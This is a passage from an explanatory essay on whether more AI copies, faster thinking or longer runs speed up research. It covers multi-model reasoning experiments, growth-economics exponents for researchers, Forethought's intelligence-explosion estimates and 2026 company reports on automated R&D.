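One mind can replace two if it can change its approach partway, but a language model that rereads its own answers often can't. Rance and colleagues therefore tried picking one of three models at random to write each new piece of text. The share of runs that entered an attractor within four states fell from 53% with GPT OSS 120B alone to 32% with the three models.

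They compared coverage after 60 attempts of each kind to see whether the serial methods now reached answers that separate attempts did not. The table gives averages over the three question sets and, for the serial attempts, over the three methods.

| Who makes the attempts | 60 separate attempts | 60 attempts that build on earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B, the strongest of the three | 75.4% | 75.1% |
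| One of the three models, picked at random each time | 74.0% | 77.3% |

With one model, serial attempts, which built on each other, had almost the same coverage as separate attempts. Mixing in the weaker models slightly reduced the coverage of separate attempts, because they replaced some of the strongest model's attempts. But it raised the coverage of serial attempts by about two points, to 3.3 points above separate attempts from the same mixture.

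The gain was uneven. Recursive self-aggregation on the olympiad problems improved from 80.0% to 87.2%, compared with 82.0% for separate attempts by the mixture. Self-refinement on the game puzzles fell from 80.7% to 77.3%. The cost of sixty attempts varies by method, since self-refinement writes a critique each time, but Rance and colleagues found similar effects when they compared methods by price.

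A weaker model can help even when its own answer is wrong. On one olympiad problem, GPT OSS 120B consistently answered 17,424, which is 132². Gemma often answered 132, and its reasoning had more errors but took a different approach. When GPT OSS 120B read both solutions, it had to explain the disagreement, found a flaw in its own solution and changed its answer to 263. In the next round it reached the correct answer, 69,169, which is 263². No single model had solved this problem, in either sequential or separate attempts. Similarly, when one of Hong and Page's searchers got stuck, the next could make progress only if it used a different method.

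Other ways of varying the attempts helped less. Rewording the question each time didn't clearly improve coverage, and neither did making the model choose its words more randomly. Among the mixtures of models, combining a larger and a smaller model from the same family gave one of the smallest gains. The same model with a reworded question, or another model from its family, may fail on many of the same problems.

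Changing models can also move a method away from a right answer, so higher coverage does not always mean a more accurate final answer. When Rance and colleagues mixed the models throughout, the final answer was less often correct than with GPT OSS 120B alone. Coverage was highest when GPT OSS 120B made about 83% of the attempts, with the weaker models used only occasionally in between. Starting with that mixture and gradually handing all the work to GPT OSS 120B improved final accuracy by 2.2 points on the olympiad problems and 2.3 on the game puzzles. It also cost about 3.5% less, because the weaker models are cheaper.

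Mixing models did harm on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which a model has to work out the rule behind some patterns. Coverage fell by five to nine points when weaker models took over some of GPT OSS 120B's attempts. GPT OSS 120B entered attractors less often on these puzzles, so it had less need of other models' ideas. Rance and colleagues suggest that this is because mathematics problems and games have clear goals, which a model can wrongly convince itself it has met, while the puzzles give it less to argue from.

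A chain of thought that passes between models is a third arrangement, in which several minds share one line of work. If one mind keeps getting stuck on a problem, two different minds taking turns may do better than two copies working in parallel or one mind working for twice as long.

### Would larger models behave the same way?

Rance and colleagues did not test the most capable models of 2026. But they combined GPT OSS 120B with Qwen3 235B, a larger model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the pair kept solving new problems after the serial method with a single model had levelled off. Mixing made results worse with a newer Qwen model, but the baselines had already solved 395 and 389 of the 400 olympiad problems, so there was almost no room to improve. More capable models may get stuck only on harder problems.

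The collapse that Ghosal and colleagues found in small models may also depend on forcing them to continue. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on factual questions they had to answer from memory. On questions that required several facts, GPT-5's accuracy rose by a few points from low to medium effort, then levelled off at high effort, although the number of tokens more than doubled. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, used over eight times as many tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no change in accuracy.

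This levelling off is easy to explain for questions of fact. A model that never learned a stranger's birthday can't work it out by thinking for longer, because reasoning only rearranges the information the model already has. A second copy won't know the date either, but a different model might, and so might the same model if it could look the date up.

More thinking can make a model too confident. GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers on one test rose by more than 15 percentage points as its average reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. Zhao and colleagues found that most of these new mistakes were on questions that a model had previously declined to answer. In one chain, a smaller OpenAI model made up supporting details as it went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005, which was wrong. A second copy that had not read this reasoning might have declined to answer, but a vote between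 the two would still require some way to tell whether a confident answer was based on knowledge.

Training can remove some weaknesses of long chains. It stopped models from repeating the kinds of mistakes in their own record, and it taught the picture model to correct itself. Mirtaheri and colleagues repeatedly trained a model that solved 21% of three-stage mazes on its own successful attempts. After four rounds it solved 92%, and its chains had become longer because it had learned to recover from wrong turns. More training may therefore help a model that wastes extra time to use it well.

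Making models larger is less likely to remove the need for a long chain on problems like the mazes. A larger model may work out more of the path at each step and so need fewer tokens before separate attempts become useful. But the theory implies that if the model has a fixed number of layers, no practical number of short chains will solve a large enough maze.

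## What is a doubled research workforce worth beside doubled speed or time?

Economists who study growth have tried to measure what additional researchers contribute across whole industries, where thousands of people work on related problems for decades. Forecasters now apply their models to AI, because a company that automated its own research could add millions of AI researchers.

In the 1990s the economist Charles Jones allowed that doubling the number of researchers might less than double the pace of progress, because some would repeat each other's work. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect. They assume that N researchers make progress N^λ times as fast as one, where λ is the parallelization exponent. If λ is 1, two researchers are twice as fast as one, and if λ is 0, the second adds nothing.

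### Two researchers for a year or one for two

If one researcher contributes one unit of effective effort in a year, that researcher contributes two units in two years. Two researchers working for one year contribute 2^λ units, which is less than two when λ is below 1.

The pair is still faster. If λ is 0.4, the pair contributes 1.32 units in a year, while the single researcher contributes one. The pair reaches two units after 18 months instead of 24, but uses 36 researcher-months instead of 24.

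| λ | Two researchers after one year | One researcher after two years | Time the pair needs to reach two units | Speed-up from 50 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 12 months | 50 |
| 0.6 | 1.52 | 2.00 | 16 months | 10.5 |
| 0.4 | 1.32 | 2.00 | 18 months | 4.8 |

With λ at 0.4, hiring 50 times as many researchers is worth about as much as making the original ones think five times as fast. Matching a 50-fold increase in speed would take almost 18,000 times as many researchers. All of these figures are for research that is pure thought, with no experiments to wait for.

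### Are researchers in each other's way, or are ideas harder to find?

A low λ is one explanation for why progress doesn't keep up with the number of researchers. Another is that the easy discoveries come first. Chan and colleagues put both into one equation, which is standard in growth economics. If A is the quality of a technology and N the number of researchers, then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) N^λ.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers produces a smaller percentage improvement each year as the technology gets better.

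Under this equation, one researcher with two years ends up ahead of two with one year whenever λ is below 1, because the quality reached depends only on total effective effort and always rises with it. Harder ideas, represented by a higher β, narrow the gap but don't reverse it.

But β makes λ very hard to measure. Suppose the number of researchers in a field doubles every ten years, and so does the quality of its technology. That fits λ = 1 and β = 1, but it fits λ = 0.4 and β = 0.4 equally well, because an economist can estimate only the ratio λ/β from steady growth. Telling the two cases apart requires a sudden change in the number of researchers. An overnight doubling would make progress twice as fast if λ is 1, but only 32% faster if λ is 0.4. Such jumps are rare, and when one happens, the money that pays for new researchers usually pays for new equipment too.

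The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky faced the same ambiguity in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which considers the returns on speed and on population separately. He had the impression that science gains far more from an extra decade than from extra people. The number of scientists had grown enormously, yet he saw no more change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. A faster mind can do decades of thinking in less calendar time, so on this view speed should be worth much more than additional people. But Yudkowsky acknowledged that problems may have become harder, with fields adding just enough scientists to keep progress steady. In that case λ could be close to 1, and the history wouldn't count against adding people.

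Estimates for AI research are no more settled. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied three areas of AI research, and Chan and colleagues average the results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Taken literally, these values mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, so two researchers working for one year would achieve more than one working for two.

There are good reasons not to take the estimate literally. Ho and Whitfill measured the number of researchers by counting the names on published papers, which misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas mattered. Computing power also grew rapidly over the same years, and Chan and colleagues warn that it may account for some of the progress credited to researchers. Even the ratio λ/β is highly uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.38 to 2.71 in one of the three areas.

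λ may also vary with the number of minds. In the earlier problem with four weeks of learning, a second mind made the search 1.56 times as fast, a λ of 0.64. A hundred minds would be only 3.4 times as fast as one, a λ of 0.27. An exponent that economists estimate from a large industry may therefore understate how much the second person adds to a project and overstate how much the millionth adds.

### Copying a researcher instead of hiring one

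Even a perfect estimate of λ for people might be wrong for copies. An expanding laboratory usually has to hire people less able than its current staff, while a copy is as able as the original.

Suppose a laboratory doubles its staff, and progress becomes 41% faster. Going by headcount, λ is 0.5. But if the recruits are only 60% as productive as the original staff, the laboratory has increased its labour by only 60%, and λ per unit of labour is 0.74. Doubling the staff with exact copies of the original researchers would then have made progress 67% faster.

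Copies also need no training, and they can share code and experiment logs. For these reasons, Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together when AI takes over research from people. He adds that AI researchers presumably won't leave to found a competitor.

On the other hand, recruits differ in education and habits, and estimates of λ for people include any benefit from that variety. Copies start without it, and the isolated AI research agents repeated many of each other's experiments. Copying therefore avoids the diminishing returns that come from hiring weaker applicants but worsens those that come from duplicated work. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and it probably depends on the number of copies. The second copy of an excellent engineer may well be worth more than the next-best applicant, but the ten-thousandth may not be.

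### Thirty copies or thirty times the speed

Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, have used the growth equation to study what would happen if AI did all AI research. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson and Daniel Eth argue that progress could keep accelerating even if an AI company never bought another chip. Better software would let the company run more AI researchers, or more able ones, on the same chips, and they would improve the software again. This loop speeds up only if software improves faster than the research effort behind it grows, and Davidson and Eth find that it probably does. They estimate that the computing needed to train or run a language model of a given ability halves about every six months.

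This argument depends only on the ratio of λ to β, but estimating the size of the first jump in speed requires λ itself. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) describes a hypothetical company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company's thinking time rises 900-fold, while its computing power for experiments stays the same.

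In Forethought's simple version of the model, the pace of progress is proportional to

(number of researchers)^(αλ) × (speed)^α,

where α is the importance of thinking relative to experiments. Forethought sets α at 0.5 and λ at 0.6. Thirty times the researchers then make progress 30^0.3, or 2.8, times as fast. Thirty times the speed makes it 30^0.5, or 5.5, times as fast. Together they make it 15 times as fast.

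Only the exponent on the number of researchers contains λ, because speeding up a researcher doesn't lead to duplicated work. But both exponents contain α, because neither extra copies nor extra speed adds computing power for experiments.

The table below uses the same formula to compare the effective effort after each doubling with that of one researcher in one year. A researcher who works for two years also has the company's computers for two years, so for a fairer comparison, the last column assumes twice as many computers in the one-year arrangements.

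| Arrangement | Same number of computers | Equal total computer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers for one year | 1.23 | 1.74 |
| One researcher at double speed for one year | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| One researcher for two years | 2.00 | 2.00 |

On these assumptions, much of the advantage of a longer project comes from extra experiments rather than extra thought. When the pair has as much computer time as the single researcher, it loses only 13% of its effort to duplication.

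Forethought says repeatedly that its assumptions are rough. The value of λ is assumed, and the full model lets the combined exponent αλ range from 0.15 to 0.6. Other ways of estimating the jump gave broadly similar answers. Five AI researchers whom Forethought cites estimated that overall AI progress would be two to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of five. Forethought treats software as half of overall progress, so a fivefold speed-up implies software progress ten times as fast. It settled on a median of eight, with a range from two to 32, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easy improvements by then. The model then gives about a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten.

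### What a fast thinker waits for

Suppose a project consists of ten rounds, each with one day of thinking and one day of training a test model, and each round depends on the result of the last. The project takes 20 days. A researcher who thinks twice as fast finishes in 15, and one who thinks 50 times as fast finishes in 10.2. Faster thinking cannot bring the project below ten days, because training alone takes that long, which is the same reasoning as in Amdahl's law.

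A fast thinker can use the spare time to plan better experiments, though. At fifty times normal speed, ten days' worth of thought takes about five hours. If that much thought before each experiment made half of them unnecessary, the project would take only six days. A second researcher at normal speed can't shorten the original chain of experiments this way, but could start another chain, based on a different idea, if there were enough computers.

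However, thinking harder can't replace every experiment. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, thinks it very unlikely that AI developers can make the time between AI generations arbitrarily short, because each way of improving a system seems to need some minimum time. If every generation is twice as good as the last and takes at least a month, quality can't double more than 12 times a year, however many researchers there are and however fast they think. Progress would still be extremely fast, but it would stop accelerating.

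For large AI models, the longest wait is usually for training. Chan and colleagues mention that developers could get around this by continuing to improve a model that has finished its main training, or by making training more efficient so that each run takes less time. Forethought tested a version of its model in which developers use some of each software improvement to shorten training, so that training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one barely changed, rising from 56% to 57%. But this version assumes that training can always get shorter, which Ord doubts.

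Computing power may limit progress more than time does. Chan and colleagues say that if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited data available suggest that better software alone can't cause explosive progress. If small experiments can predict what will work at large scale, computing power is a much looser limit. They call for more data to settle the question.

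### A company with only a week

It is hard to picture what a company could do with 200,000 researchers thinking 50 times as fast as people do. Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) suggests starting from the opposite case. If having fewer and slower researchers would make a company achieve far less, having more and faster ones should make it achieve far more.

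| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | The median at a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company that has expanded quickly | The world's 100 best |
| AI chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

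The automated company's 50 years represent one calendar year in which everyone thinks 50 times as fast. It has fewer chips so that all three companies have the same total computing. Greenblatt guesses that the normal company would need at most a tenth of its year to match what the slow company achieves in its week. If the step from the normal company to the automated one is about as large, the automated company should progress at least ten times as fast. His best guess is about 20 times.

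Greenblatt and Lifland allow for stepping on toes by making the workforce grow fivefold in the first step and fiftyfold in the second. This is like assuming λ is 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 people, and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. Since 5^0.7 is about 3.1 and 50^0.3 is about 3.2, the extra people are worth about the same in both steps.

They also assume that AI developers have overcome the lack of diversity among copies. The result depends only partly on this assumption, because most of the gain comes from speed. Fifty times the speed and 3.2 times the effective workforce multiply the company's thinking about 160-fold. If thinking has an exponent of 0.5, as in Forethought's model, progress becomes 13 times as fast, before counting the researchers' greater ability. If the extra copies added nothing, progress would still become seven times as fast.

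The comparison may fail if today's companies have a good balance between researchers and computers. Similarly, a farmer would grow far less wheat with 100 times less water, but might grow hardly any more with 100 times more. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that AI research is like this, because the computing it uses has grown more than ten-million-fold in 12 years without making researchers useless. A commenter on the post replied that what matters is the number of experiments near the largest scale, which hasn't grown because the largest models have grown too. Greenblatt answered that a company could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments near that size. He estimated that this might mean training with a thousandth of the computing, which would lose about four years' worth of software progress.

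Another argument for symmetry is that nothing seems special about human speed. Aliens who thought 50 times more slowly than people would find an ordinary AI company as impressively fast as we find the automated company, and they might also wonder whether so much speed could be useful. Unless we have a specific reason to think speed stops being useful just above the human level, our doubts are no better founded than theirs. This is a good reason not to assume that extra speed is worthless, but it doesn't establish the factor of ten, which is only a guess about a company that has never existed.

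### A ceiling on useful researchers

With any fixed λ above zero, enough researchers can achieve anything in any length of time. If λ is 0.4, a company could do a year's work in a day by hiring about 2.5 million times as many people. Trammell thinks this is implausible. In his example, no number of engineers could make a robot factory twice as productive in ten minutes. Economists have tested their models on growth of a few percent a year. Chan and colleagues cite Trammell's work as a reason to doubt that the models hold for enormous numbers of researchers.

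Trammell proposes that at any moment there is a limit to how many researchers a field can use. Effective research effort is then the smaller of the effort available and the effort the field can divide up and recombine. If a field can use 10,000 researchers, going from 4,000 to 8,000 helps, but going from 10,000 to 200,000 doesn't. He calls whatever raises the limit "parallelization technology", such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents or a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a factory at once.

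No company could have enough chips to run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Trammell calculates that even if each of a model's 10 trillion adjustable numbers could only be 0 or 1, storing all the possible versions would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and they choose better once they have seen earlier results.

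He thinks that the limit has seldom mattered in the past, because fields usually ran short of researchers first. It may matter once AI makes researchers plentiful, and he distinguishes three cases:

- If the limit rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, it never gets in the way, and the usual models hold.
- If it rises more slowly than that, but still faster than steady growth requires, progress accelerates, but more slowly than the usual models predict.
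- If it rises only fast enough for steady growth, automation may make progress faster, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

A simplified example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the company starts exactly at the limit, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.3. Software quality takes a year to double at first, and each doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers.

| When the number of researchers doubles, the limit | Usable researchers after ten doublings | Time the next doubling takes |
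|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 1,024 times as many | 1.5 months |
| Rises by 68% | 181 times as many | 4.2 months |
| Rises by 41% | 32 times as many | 12 months |

The company has 1,024 times as many AI researchers in every row, but in the last row it can use only about 3% of them.

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, as Trammell admits. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same task for the same length of time, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train. Because the period is fixed, the experiment would separate the effect of more agents from the effect of ideas getting harder to find over time. Researchers could see at what group size extra agents mostly repeat work or get in each other's way, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools. Gao, Fang and Zitnik's test of isolated and coordinated agents was similar, but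 it gave each arrangement the same number of experiments rather than the same amount of time.

Trammell's limit applies to the number of researchers, so research could still speed up in other ways. AI researchers could become cleverer, as he says, and faster chips could shorten their thinking and their experiments. AI researchers might also coordinate far better than people do. Forethought suggests that copies could exchange their internal states directly instead of writing to each other, and guesses that better coordination might be worth a factor of three to ten. Better coordination could raise the limit a lot, but it would do little to shorten experiments that have to be run one after another.

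The limit almost never matters for two minds. A field with enough work for 10,000 people has enough for two, although a single narrow problem may not have enough separate parts to divide between them.

### Can the copies take different problems?

Someone might object that no sensible manager would put a million copies on one problem. Copies working on unrelated problems, like the two mathematicians who took one theorem each, don't duplicate each other's work, so λ is effectively 1.

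The problems may not be equally valuable. Suppose that the second-best problem is worth half as much as the best, the third-best a third as much, and so on, and that each takes one mind a year. A hundred copies with a problem each would achieve only about five times as much in a year as one copy would. But one mind working through the same list for a hundred years would achieve no more. The return is low because the remaining problems are worth less, and this limits the value of extra time as much as that of extra copies.

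But being able to work on different problems is a weak reason to expect a λ above the usual estimates. Those estimates come from whole fields in which researchers already choose different problems, so they reflect the stepping on toes that remains after researchers have spread out.

Separate problems can also turn out to be connected. Suppose two copies each find a way to cut the cost of training an AI model by 20%. If the two methods work independently, the cost falls to 64% of what it was. If they remove the same waste, it falls only to 80%, so the second discovery adds nothing even though the copies ran different experiments. If one method works only after the other is in place, the copy working on it may have to wait. Trammell's technical paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, suggests checking which past improvements to NanoGPT researchers could have discovered at the same time.

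### What AI companies reported in late 2026

AI companies now have some experience of adding a large AI workforce. At Anthropic, according to Chan and colleagues, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents in OpenAI's research organisation do 3.1 workdays of work for every eight hours of human work. In June 2026, the agents were still doing less work than the people. By mid-August, the median researcher with coding agents was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest users more than ten times that.

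These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster research goes. If each agent-workday were worth a human one, OpenAI would have about four times as much research labour as its people supply. With Forethought's exponent of 0.3 for extra workers, this would make progress about 50% faster. The true figure could be lower, since agents may do easier work than people or duplicate each other's work. It could be higher if agents finish tasks sooner, letting researchers get through more steps in sequence.

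Google DeepMind tried to measure AI's effect on progress and found no clear speed-up. It published the findings in an October 2026 safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, which the technology site iXBT summarises in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, and the share of code changes left entirely to agents had risen from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. But people still had to correct about 88% of changes, and they remained essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong.

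DeepMind also tracks its models' capabilities with an index that combines 92 tests. The index had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, but this 30% increase in pace was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power. The report also drew on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI, notes that Argon had not reached DeepMind's warning thresholds for automating or accelerating AI research, according to its model card.

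Given Amdahl's law, it isn't surprising that AI can write most of a company's code without making its research much faster. If writing code takes a fifth of a project's time, doing it instantly makes the project only 25% faster.

People at Google have described the situation very differently. In the same month as the report, co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors and that Google was getting onto the path of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, went further in an interview with the Financial Times. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* and Mathur's (2026) *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* both report that he attributed faster development and the models' better performance to advances in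 self-improvement.

Brin's statement is compatible with the report, since AI can help build a model without noticeably speeding up the work overall. Kavukcuoglu's is harder to reconcile with it because he said self-improvement had increased the pace. Things may have changed in the weeks between the report and his interview, when Google released further models, or he may have counted gains that the index was too noisy to confirm. The report is better evidence about the period up to October because it gives the measurements behind its conclusion, while the accounts of his interview contain no figure for the speed-up.
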